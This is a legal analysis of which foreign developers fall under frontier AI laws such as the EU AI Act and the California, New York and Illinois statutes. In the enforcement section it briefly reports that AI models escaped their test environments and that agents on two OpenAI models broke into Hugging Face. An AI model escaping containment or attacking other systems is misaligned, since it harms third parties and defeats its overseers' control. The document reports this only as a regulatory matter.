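# Extraterritorial scope clauses in frontier AI statutes: which foreign developers the laws cover

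## What a scope clause does and the questions it raises

A scope clause sets out which persons, things and acts a statute covers. In frontier AI laws, which deal with the largest general-purpose models, it also determines how far the law applies outside the jurisdiction that passed it. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. In July 2026, Illinois became the third US state with such a law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Several Asian countries also have laws. A developer anywhere in the world may have to work out which of these laws bind it.

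Suppose a company in Singapore trains a language model in a data centre there, runs the model on rented servers in New York, and sells subscriptions to customers in France. The EU's law covers the company because it supplies French customers. New York's law will cover it too, if the model is large enough and if running it on servers in the state amounts to operating it there. The company has no office, server or customer in California, but that state's definition of a developer depends on having trained a large enough model and does not mention location.

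### Where in a model's life a law can attach

During training, the developer runs a large body of data through the model and adjusts its numerical parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's lifecycle as beginning at the start of the "large pre-training run", which builds its general abilities, and as including the same developer's later work on the model. A legislature can tie duties to training based on where the data centre is or where the developer is based, or without naming a place. AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

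A developer may use a model internally, to write code or run experiments, without supplying it to anyone. For internal use, the natural connecting factors (the facts that tie the developer to the legislating state) are the locations of its staff and servers. SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The European Commission treats internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the model is used for processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the Union.

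Release is the most obvious connection between a foreign developer and a legislature's territory, because it creates a customer or a download there. The EU term is "placing on the market", which means the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of commercial activity, whether paid or free. A developer can do this through a download, a cloud service, a copy on a customer's own machines, or an API, which lets other firms' software call the model. SB 53 uses "deploy", which means making the model available to a third party. The definition excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so giving a model to outside testers does not count as deploying it.

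A model can enter a country where its developer never sold anything if a second firm builds it into a product and sells the product there. On the European Commission's reading, the model is then on the Union market and the original developer is responsible for it, unless that developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the Union. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act also covers providers and deployers in third countries if someone uses the output of their AI system in the Union. An AI system is the working product that contains the model, and its foreign operator may not know where an output such as a report or a score ends up.

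The following table lists the connecting factors open to a legislature and the place to which each would point in the Singapore example.

| Connecting factor | Stage | Place in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Site of the training run | Training | Singapore |
| Developer's place of incorporation or main office | Any | Singapore |
| Site of the servers that run the model | Internal use, release | New York |
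| Sale, download or user | Release | France |
| Sale of another firm's product that contains the model | Integration | Wherever that firm sells |
| Use of the output | After release | France, and anywhere a customer sends it |
| Harm or another substantial effect | Any | Wherever the harm falls |
| Origin of the chips or of the technology behind them | Training | The United States, if US technology went into them |

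The stage at which a duty arises determines how easily a developer can stay outside the law. If a duty arises on release, a developer can avoid it by not releasing. SB 53 requires a transparency report before or when a developer deploys a new frontier model, so a developer that keeps its model in-house does not have to produce one. The EU AI Act goes further and excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. But the danger can begin before release. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same four words. Thieves who copy an unreleased model can do damage with it in a country where nobody offered it for sale.

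Tying the duty to training deals with that problem but creates another, because the training may take place outside the legislating state, for example in Singapore. If the statute names no place, then on its face it covers every developer that crosses the threshold, including one that has never dealt with anybody in that state. A court might read the statute more narrowly or hold that the state lacks the authority to go so far, but until a court rules, the developer can't be sure whether it has to comply.

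California has already moved partway from regulating training to regulating deployment. An early draft of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required a developer to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination" before it started training. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the successor, SB 53, as focused on the deployment stage. That is accurate for the transparency report but less accurate for the duties to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and submit summaries on internal use, which apply even if the developer has not released the model.

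One EU duty can arise before training ends and still has a territorial link. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the higher of the two EU thresholds. Because developers allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate before the main training run starts whether the model will cross it. The Commission describes the duty as falling on those who train a model with a view to placing it on the market, so the territorial link is an intention to sell in the EU.

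### Authority to make law, to hear a case and to enforce

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for three different powers. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) gives the definitions from the fourth Restatement of US foreign relations law, an influential summary published by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make law that applies to persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its authority to apply law to someone through courts or tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel compliance. Different rules govern each power, so a state can have one without the others.

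A legislature that writes a scope clause exercises only its prescriptive jurisdiction. If California's attorney general sued the Singapore company, a court would still have to decide whether it had power over the company. US lawyers call this personal jurisdiction, and the American Society of International Law (ASIL) places it under jurisdiction to adjudicate. If the state won but the company kept no money, staff or equipment in the United States, officials would have little to seize. The EU partly addresses this difficulty by requiring most foreign providers to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before they place a model on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models with fines from 2 August 2026.

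International law accepts only some connecting factors as a basis for making law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* lists conduct within the territory, conduct abroad with substantial effects in the territory, the activities of a state's own nationals, and certain conduct abroad against the state's security. Under the fourth edition, such bases rest on a general test, a "genuine connection" between the state and the subject of the regulation. Ryngaert regrets that its drafters did not define the test more closely, because some territorial links are very weak. His example is a payment in dollars that is linked to US territory only because a bank there clears it. A rented server in New York whose customers are all in France would be a similarly doubtful link.

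### What 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 operations mean

The EU and the three US states sort models by the number of arithmetic operations, such as single additions or multiplications, used to train them. For many large language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10^22 operations. A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips achieve. With the Commission's figures for the H100, a common training chip (989 trillion operations a second at peak, half of it achieved), ten thousand chips would pass 10^23 operations in under six hours, 10^25 in about 23 days and 10^26 in about 234 days.

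The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, set a threshold of 10^23 training operations. A model above it probably counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, but a model that only transcribes speech does not count even at 10^24. The AI Act itself sets a threshold of 10^25, above which the law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" and imposes further duties on evaluation, incident reporting and security. The developer may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26, in definitions that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls materially identical. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that this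 number matches a reporting threshold in the earlier federal Executive Order 14110. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but is not a frontier model in the three states. All these thresholds apply regardless of where the chips are located, so training abroad does not help a developer avoid them.

### The order of questions

A foreign developer can find out whether an AI statute binds it by answering the following questions in order. If the answer to the question about the person, the model or the territory is "no", the statute normally does not apply, and the developer can skip the later questions except the one about export controls.

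1. Who is the regulated person? In the EU it is the provider, who develops a model or has it developed and places it on the market under its own name. If the Singapore company had trained its model on commission for a Korean firm that sells it in France, the Korean firm would be the provider. California's definition, which looks to whoever trained the model, points more naturally to the company in Singapore. Some of the state duties fall only on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million together with their affiliates.

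2. Is the model above the threshold? The developer has to count more than the original run. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the European Commission also includes the computing that produced synthetic training data, unless those data are publicly accessible.

3. Did the connecting act happen in the territory? New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois has a similar limit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* finds no counterpart in the California law, so there the answer has to come from interpretation. For federal statutes US courts start from a presumption against extraterritoriality: they read a statute as confined to US territory unless Congress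 has clearly indicated otherwise.

4. Does a court have power over the developer? In the United States this depends on the developer's own contacts with the place where the court sits.

5. Does constitutional or international law limit the claim? A US state has to respect the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine by which judges strike down state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden trade across state lines. MultiState suggests that New York's territorial wording could help its law to survive a challenge on this ground. A state's claim over a foreign company also raises the international requirement of a genuine connection.

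6. Do export controls attach to the model or the chips anyway? These rules form a separate body of federal law and do not depend on whether the developer has customers in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls can cover a chip made in Asia because its maker used US technology or equipment based on it. The company in Singapore might fall outside every AI statute and still be unable to obtain its training chips without a licence from Washington.

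## When a foreign model counts as placed on the EU market

For general-purpose models, the EU's territorial test depends on where the model is supplied. Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act applies to providers that place such models on the market in the Union, whether they are established there or in a third country. The clause does not mention where the model was trained. A Singapore company that sells its model to French customers therefore has the same duties as a competitor that trained its model in Lyon. A French laboratory that trained a model in Lyon and sold it only in Brazil would not, by those sales, have placed it on the Union market.

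### The wording of the definitions

Two provisions together define placing on the market. Article 3(9) requires the supply to be the first in the Union, and Article 3(10) requires it to be commercial and meant for distribution or use there.

The word "first" refers to the Union, so earlier sales elsewhere do not count. This affects when a developer has to comply. The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission notes that providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the Union market before the duties began. Suppose two companies in Singapore finished training similar models in spring 2025. One opened its service to Europeans in June and has until August 2027 to comply. The other sold only in Asia until October and had to comply as soon as it took a European customer.

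"First" also applies to the model, not to each version of it. The Commission treats a developer's later work on its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, so an update is not a new placing. An older model therefore keeps the 2027 deadline when it is updated. A successor built from a new large pre-training run would be a different model and would not get that deadline.

Supply must take place in the course of a commercial activity, but the product can be free. The guidelines refer to the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, which describes commercial activity as supply in a business-related context. Relevant factors include how regular the supplies are, what the product is and what the supplier intends. Occasional supply by charities and hobbyists does not, in principle, count. A foreign company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid cloud service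 is clearly acting commercially.

A university group that publishes a model alongside a paper has a better argument for being outside the law. A footnote in the guidelines gives it some support. When the European Commission raised its proposed threshold to 10^23 operations, it set aside several smaller models that academic groups and other non-commercial actors had trained only for research, because it considered them unrepresentative of the models that should be in scope. Article 2(6) of the Act separately excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

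### The routes into the Union

The European Commission counts a model as placed on the EU market when a customer there can first use it through an API, wherever the model was trained or is hosted. For example, a model whose weights stay on a server in Singapore is placed on the EU market when a customer in France becomes the first in the EU to get API access.

A download moves the weights themselves across the border. Many developers upload their weights to another company's online repository. The Commission regards the developer, not the repository's operator, as the provider, so a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights on an American site still has the provider's duties.

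Developers also reach Europeans through finished products, such as a chatbot on a website or an app in an app store. Under Recital 97 of the Act, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system on the market, the model counts as placed on the market too. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls this a "legal fiction". The developer then has the duties for the model in addition to any duties for the system, even if it never offers the model separately.

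The Commission's other examples, such as software libraries and physical copies, do not show when a website that anyone in the world can open is "on the Union market". A useful comparison is Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, which treats an online offer as made in the Union if the seller targets users there, as shown by factors such as delivery areas, languages and means of payment. It is not enough that Europeans can open the website.

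That regulation applies to AI systems, and a court could use the same approach for models. A company that advertises its chatbot only in Singapore and charges in Singapore dollars could then argue that the chatbot is not on the Union market, even if Europeans can load the page. That argument becomes much weaker once the company knowingly accepts subscribers with French billing addresses, because it is then supplying users in France.

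### Supply through another firm

The Commission's guidelines also deal with developers that supply other firms instead of the public. The table applies the guidelines' three supply-chain cases to the Singapore company.

| Arrangement | When the model reaches the Union market | Provider of the model |
|---|---|---|
| The company supplies its model to a firm in Spain | On supply to the Spanish firm | The Singapore company |
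| It supplies a firm in Korea, which sells a product containing the model in Spain | When the product goes on sale in Spain | The Singapore company |
| It supplies the Korean firm but has clearly excluded the Union, and the Korean firm sells in Spain anyway | When the product goes on sale in Spain | The Korean firm |

In the second arrangement, the Singapore company may never have dealt with a European, and the guidelines include no test of whether it knew of the Korean firm's plans. The European Commission justifies this result as a way to ensure that all general-purpose models used in the Union comply with the Act. The result fits the Act's wording less well, because Article 3(3) requires the provider itself to place the model on the market, and here the Korean firm put the product on sale in Spain.

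The third arrangement fits the definition poorly for the opposite reason, because the Korean firm has placed the model on the market but neither developed it nor had it developed. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) states cautiously that a developer that clearly excludes distribution in the EU "may not be considered" the provider. The Commission's interpretation has a practical advantage, because it leaves one firm responsible in every arrangement. But only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the meaning of the Act.

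The Korean firm would also struggle to carry out its new duties. As the model's provider, it would have to document how the Singapore company trained and tested the model and publish a summary of the training content. It may have none of that information, and a developer avoiding the European market has little reason to supply it. Selling in Spain would probably also breach the licence. A careful firm would negotiate for the documents and the permission before choosing the model, or choose a different one.

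A firm that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider too. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, that means more than 10^24. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its own changes and the data used to make them. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission.

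Most fine-tuning abroad falls far short of the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. In those cases, the original developer remains responsible for the model, even if someone else adapted the version that reaches Europe.

### What it takes to exclude the Union

In the third arrangement, the European Commission requires a clear and unequivocal exclusion of both the distribution and the use of the model in the Union, including its integration into systems meant for sale or use there. The guidelines do not specify whether a sentence in a licence is enough or whether the developer must also block access.

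Meta's licences show that excluding EU licensees may not keep a model out of the EU. Meta released Llama 3.2, a family of downloadable models, in September 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. Its acceptable use policies for both families withhold the licence for the multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. End users of products or services that contain the models are exempt from the restriction.

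This exclusion depends on where the licensee is based, while the Commission's test depends on where the model is distributed and used. A company in Texas can take the licence, build Llama 4 into an app and sell the app in Germany without breaching the restriction. The Commission expects a developer to rule out this kind of integration. Under the guidelines as written, Meta would therefore probably remain the provider.

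The clause could even leave Meta with less time to comply. If it keeps the models off the Union market at first, they would count as placed on that market when the first product containing them went on sale there. If that happened after 2 August 2025, Meta would not have the extra two years.

Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video model, is much closer to the Commission's wording. It excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and forbids use of the model or its outputs there. A Texan firm would still be acting outside the licence if it sold a product containing HunyuanVideo in the EU. If the model is general-purpose, that firm should be the provider under the third arrangement.

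Neither licence physically prevents a person in Milan from downloading the openly available weights. The Act's definitions partly support the developer because they refer to supply "for" distribution or use on the Union market. A developer that forbids European use can argue that it did not supply the model for that purpose, and the Commission links the possibility of exclusion to this definition in a footnote. But the Commission's examples of placing on the market include uploading a model to a public repository for direct download. The developer also knows that Europeans can download the files, and it may benefit when they do.

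A court would probably consider the developer's conduct as well as its written terms. A developer can use a model repository that lets it require an application before each download, and refuse applicants in the EU. An API provider can block European internet addresses and reject European payment cards. Some people will get around such measures, for example by routing their traffic through another country, but that alone should not count as supply to the EU, because the developer was trying to prevent it. If the developer forbids European use in its licence but advertises to European businesses, the exclusion is hardly unequivocal.

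### Open weights under the Act

Publishing a model's weights does not take it outside the EU AI Act. Article 2(12) excludes many AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but it does not mention models. Providers of qualifying open-source models are exempt from some duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. Exempt providers do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for firms that build on the model, and those based outside the Union do not have to appoint a representative there. All of them still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training content.

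To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, charge nothing for the model, and let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission allows developers to check users for safety reasons, provided the checks do not unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin. It refuses the exemption if the licence limits the model to research or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. Llama's licence sets such a threshold at 700 million monthly users.

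A licence that excludes Europeans would presumably fail the same conditions for the open-source exemption, since it does not make the model available to everyone. A foreign developer that relies on such a clause therefore risks having all the duties of a provider, including those a truly open licence would have removed, if a court finds the exclusion too weak. If the exclusion works, the developer has no duties under Article 2(1)(a) and does not need the exemption.

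### Copyright and training abroad

The Act's copyright duty concerns how the developer gathered its training data, possibly years before any sale in the Union. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider to have a policy for complying with Union copyright law. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. The provider's policy must include identifying and respecting those reservations. Under Recital 106, the duty applies to any provider placing a model on the Union market, regardless of the jurisdiction where the copying for training took place. The stated aim is to stop providers gaining an advantage in the Union by following lower copyright standards elsewhere.

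Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 allows a person with lawful access to works to copy them for computational data analysis, and owners cannot opt out. The Singapore company could therefore copy a French photographer's pictures in Singapore without breaking Singapore law, despite a rights reservation on her website. But if it wants to sell the resulting model in France, under recital 106 it should have respected the reservation.

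Critics object that the EU is regulating foreign training this way. Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs copying within that country. In 2025, Getty Images dropped the training claim from its London lawsuit against Stability AI over an image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. In the Singapore case, recital 106 would give a European reservation an effect that copyright law does not.

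Article 53 of the Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with Union copyright law, which does not ordinarily govern a copy made in Singapore. Only the recital clearly extends the duty to such copies. Recitals can guide interpretation, but the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that they have no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from a law's operative provisions. A provider could therefore argue that its policy need not cover copying done outside the Union.

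The Commission's best reply is that the duty is a condition of sale. The EU already places such conditions on goods. It restricts the sale of cosmetics tested on animals, and in 2016 the Court of Justice held that the restriction can cover tests done outside the EU if the seller relies on the results to prove safety in the EU. Without the recital, a developer could escape the duty by renting servers in a country with looser rules, which would leave competitors that train in Europe worse off.

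This reply is persuasive as policy, but it does not remove the doubt about the text, and it understates the practical effect. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, so a company with one global model has to follow European reservations everywhere or give up the European market. The European Commission makes some allowance for models placed on the market before August 2025. Providers need not retrain these models or remove what the models learned from particular works where this is impossible for past actions or would be a disproportionate burden, but they have to disclose and justify the gaps.

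### The representative in the Union

Article 54 requires most foreign providers to appoint an authorised representative, who checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking its obligations, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Under Article 2(1)(f), the Act also applies directly to representatives, so the Commission has somebody in the Union it can turn to.

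A developer must make the appointment before its model reaches the market, which is easy if it plans its own European launch. This is harder in the second arrangement, because the model reaches the Union when a customer's product goes on sale there, and the developer may learn of the sale only afterwards. The developer can reduce this risk by contractually requiring customers to give notice before selling into the Union.

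Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies to have made this appointment. His firm has a commercial interest in the advice, but the Act itself requires the appointment.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, require changes to it and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A foreign company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, even if it earned little of that turnover in Europe.

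The Commission can also act without seizing assets or entering a foreign country. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces an implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, that covers the technical means by which a provider must give evaluators access to its model. The Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the Union market or order its recall, as a spokesman said on 11 September after incidents involving AI agents. A developer with no property in Europe might leave a fine unpaid, but it would lose its European customers if the Commission closed the market to its model.

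The Commission's only known formal steps so far are requests for information. The AI Office sent the first ones on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set dealt with safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the recipients included Chinese companies. A request for information is not a finding that the recipient has broken the law.

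On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. In one case in July, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a US platform that hosts AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She said formal investigations were possible but did not announce one.

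It is unresolved whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model reaches the market, except in real-world conditions, so a provider could argue that an accident with an unreleased model falls outside the Act. The Commission treats a model as the same model through all stages of its development, so it could reply that the unreleased model was a version of one already on the market. It could also argue that a test becomes a test in real-world conditions when it ends in an attack on another company. The Commission's first argument depends on which versions Europeans can use, which it declined to discuss in September, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

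Enforcement will depend partly on whether a provider has signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta has not. The European Commission will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code. Other companies must show that they comply in other ways, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

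The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left the territorial test in Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act unchanged. It amended Article 2's paragraphs on regulated products and data protection, but its main changes concern AI systems. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

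The Omnibus also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers placing such systems on the EU market, putting them into service and using them in the Union. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the same day and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

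## Foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU

The EU AI Act can apply to a foreign company even if only its AI system's output reaches the Union. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers of AI systems in third countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The system can run on a server in Toronto, and nobody in Europe needs access to it.

Recital 22 explains why the clause exists with an example, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 22* page. A firm in the Union hires a foreign firm for an activity that involves a high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of certain regulated products. The foreign firm uses the system abroad to process data from the Union and sends back the output, so the system never reaches the Union market.

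*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) applies this example to recruitment. Suppose a manufacturer in Munich pays a company in Manila to rank its job applicants with AI. If the manufacturer ran the ranking system itself, Article 2(1)(b) would cover it as a deployer in the Union. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for more than private purposes. Because the manufacturer buys the rankings as a service, it arguably doesn't use an AI system. The same software would then rank the applicants without the Act's safeguards, unless the Act covered the company in Manila.

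*First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) gives a broader reason for the Act's wide territorial scope. The most powerful technology companies come from outside the Union, so the Act has to secure fair competition as well as people's rights.

### The four elements of the clause

The clause covers providers and deployers. The company in Manila is clearly a deployer, but it is less clear whether the firm that built its ranking software is a provider. That firm is a provider only if it placed its system on the Union market or put it into service. A developer with only Philippine customers can qualify only through "putting into service", which Article 3(11) defines as supply for first use directly to the deployer "or for own use in the Union".

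*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that the meaning of "in the Union" in the Act's definition of "putting into service" remains unclear. If the phrase limits only own use, supplying a system to a Philippine customer is enough to make a foreign developer a provider. If it also limits supply to a deployer, the output clause's reference to providers covers very little, and a court would probably avoid that result.

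The provider or deployer must also be established or located in a third country. The Act exempts foreign public authorities and international organisations when they use AI under law enforcement or judicial cooperation agreements with the Union or its member states, provided they offer adequate safeguards. It also exempts foreign systems whose output is used in the Union only for military, defence or national security purposes.

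Output includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, according to recital 12. A company might try to avoid the clause by putting a person between the system and the European customer. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that this could cast doubt on whether an AI system produced what the customer received. If staff in Manila copy the five highest-ranked names into an email, the list is still the system's recommendation in substance. The company has a better argument that the clause doesn't apply if the staff interview the candidates and reach their own conclusions. The clause does not require the output to be the "controlling" factor in a decision, a condition that the recruiting platform Workday has proposed for AI policies.

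The Act does not define what counts as use of an output in the Union. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) lists this among the questions that still need careful interpretation. It contrasts a credit score that an African company produces for a European lender with a fraud-detection tool that an African bank uses only for itself. The lender's reliance on the score is a clear case of use in the Union.

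The clause probably does not cover cases in which an AI system affects people in the Union but nobody there uses its output. If a landlord in Toronto uses an AI score to reject an applicant who lives in Berlin, the landlord is using the score in Canada. If an AI agent attacks a hospital in Milan from a server abroad, the agent's actions may be output, but nobody in Milan uses them in the ordinary sense of "use".

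### Whether European use must be intended

Recital 22 extends the Act to foreign operators to the extent that their output is "intended to be used in the Union". Article 2(1)(c) does not require this intent. The difference matters when output reaches the Union without the operator's knowledge. Suppose a consultancy in Toronto uses an AI system to write a report on the battery industry for a Canadian client. The client forwards the report to its office in Berlin, where managers rely on it.

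Read literally, the article covers the consultancy because the managers in Berlin are using the output. The drafting history supports this reading. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put "intended to be used" into the article itself, but the final article kept "is used", the wording of the Commission's 2021 proposal. The consultancy cannot rely on the recital's wording in place of the article's, because recitals do not override a law's operative provisions.

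The drafting history also gives the consultancy some support. The 2021 draft of the recital had only "used", so the legislature added "intended" deliberately and presumably meant it to have some effect. The clause's purpose of preventing evasion helps too, because the consultancy is not evading anything if it does not know about Berlin. *The 'Bouncing Ball' Effect of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Yusifli, 2024) describes the foreign deployers in scope as employers who intend to use AI on workers in the Union, but it does not discuss the difference between the article and the recital, so it is limited support for an intention requirement.

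The best argument against the literal reading is that a company can hardly comply with a rule if it cannot tell beforehand whether the rule applies. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* observes that providers would have to anticipate, while developing a system, whether anyone will later use its results in the Union. A client's email could create duties that the provider should have met before it finished the system.

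A court could reconcile the two texts by requiring European use to be reasonably foreseeable. The clause would then cover the consultancy if the client had mentioned its Berlin office, but probably not if the client forwarded the report unexpectedly. An operator could not avoid coverage by declining to ask obvious questions about where its work was going. The following table compares this approach with the literal reading.

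| Facts | Covered if actual use is enough? | Covered if use must be foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| A Berlin firm orders the report from Toronto | Yes | Yes |
| A Canadian client orders it and mentions that its Berlin office will use it | Yes | Yes |
| A Canadian client forwards it to Berlin without warning | Yes | Probably not |
| A Toronto landlord uses a score to reject an applicant living in Berlin | Probably not | Probably not |

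The result of a foreseeability test is less certain for the firm that built the consultancy's writing software. That firm could not have predicted this particular report, but it may know that some of its customers have European clients. A court would have to decide whether this knowledge is enough. If it is, most large providers of writing software would be in scope despite the foreseeability requirement.

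### The narrower test in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, also covers companies outside the Union, but its test is more specific. Article 3(2) covers such a company only when it processes the personal data of people in the Union and the processing relates to offering them goods or services or to monitoring their behaviour there. A report on the battery industry would normally fall outside this test, wherever the client sent it.

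The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, says in its 2019 guidelines that a foreign company meets the GDPR's targeting test only if it targets people in the Union. A US company whose news app is aimed only at the US market does not meet the test, even if an American tourist uses the app in Europe. For offers of goods and services, the company's intention matters, but authorities can infer it from signs such as language, currency and delivery to EU countries.

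A British businessman sued Forensic News, a US investigative website with a handful of subscribers in Europe, in the English courts. In January 2021 the High Court ruled that his GDPR claim could not go ahead because the site did not target the UK. The Court of Appeal disagreed that December, but ruled only that the claim was arguable.

Regulators have interpreted monitoring broadly. Clearview AI, a US company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and lets police forces search them. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total, although it said it had no customers in the EU. In October 2025 the UK's Upper Tribunal also held that data protection law covered Clearview's processing for foreign law enforcement agencies.

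These decisions do not settle the meaning of the AI Act. The EU legislature already had a targeting test in the GDPR but chose different words for Article 2(1)(c), which favours the literal reading. Still, the regulators' practice shows that an authority can apply an intention requirement without proving what anyone was thinking, which removes one objection to such a requirement.

The two laws also treat outsourcing differently. Under the GDPR, the Munich manufacturer remains responsible for its applicants' data as the controller, the party that decides why and how to process it. The manufacturer must bind the Manila company by contract. The AI Act instead puts duties directly on the Manila company, because the manufacturer may not count as a deployer.

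### Output from a system and duties for its model

The most important limit for frontier developers is that Article 2(1)(c) refers only to AI systems, while Article 2(1)(a), on supply to the Union, refers to both systems and general-purpose AI models. The drafters evidently knew that models have outputs, because the research exclusion in Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models, including their output".

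Suppose the Toronto consultancy's writing software contains a model that the Singapore company supplies only in Canada. When the report reaches Berlin, Article 2(1)(c) may cover the consultancy and the software firm. It does not cover the Singapore company, which neither provides nor uses the writing system. That company could take on a model provider's duties if the software itself were sold in the Union, but the report alone does not create them.

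This limit makes little difference to a company that already sells its models in Europe, but it matters to a developer that serves only customers in its own country, even if those customers send large amounts of AI-written text or code to the EU.

The limit is weaker if a developer produces the output with its own model. If the Singapore company uses its model to write reports and sells the reports to firms in Berlin, it both provides and deploys the system. The European Commission would probably treat the model as placed on the market, because its internal use is essential to a service for third parties.

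Pistillo makes a related argument about developers that keep their best models for their own staff. Such a company usually builds the model into a system with tools and permissions that let it write code or run experiments. Using that system internally can amount to putting it into service. Recital 97's rule for models built into their provider's own system also covers systems put into service, so the model duties would apply even though the company never released the model.

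Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that a company places a model on the market simply by using it in its own business. He finds this less persuasive because it would remove most of the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

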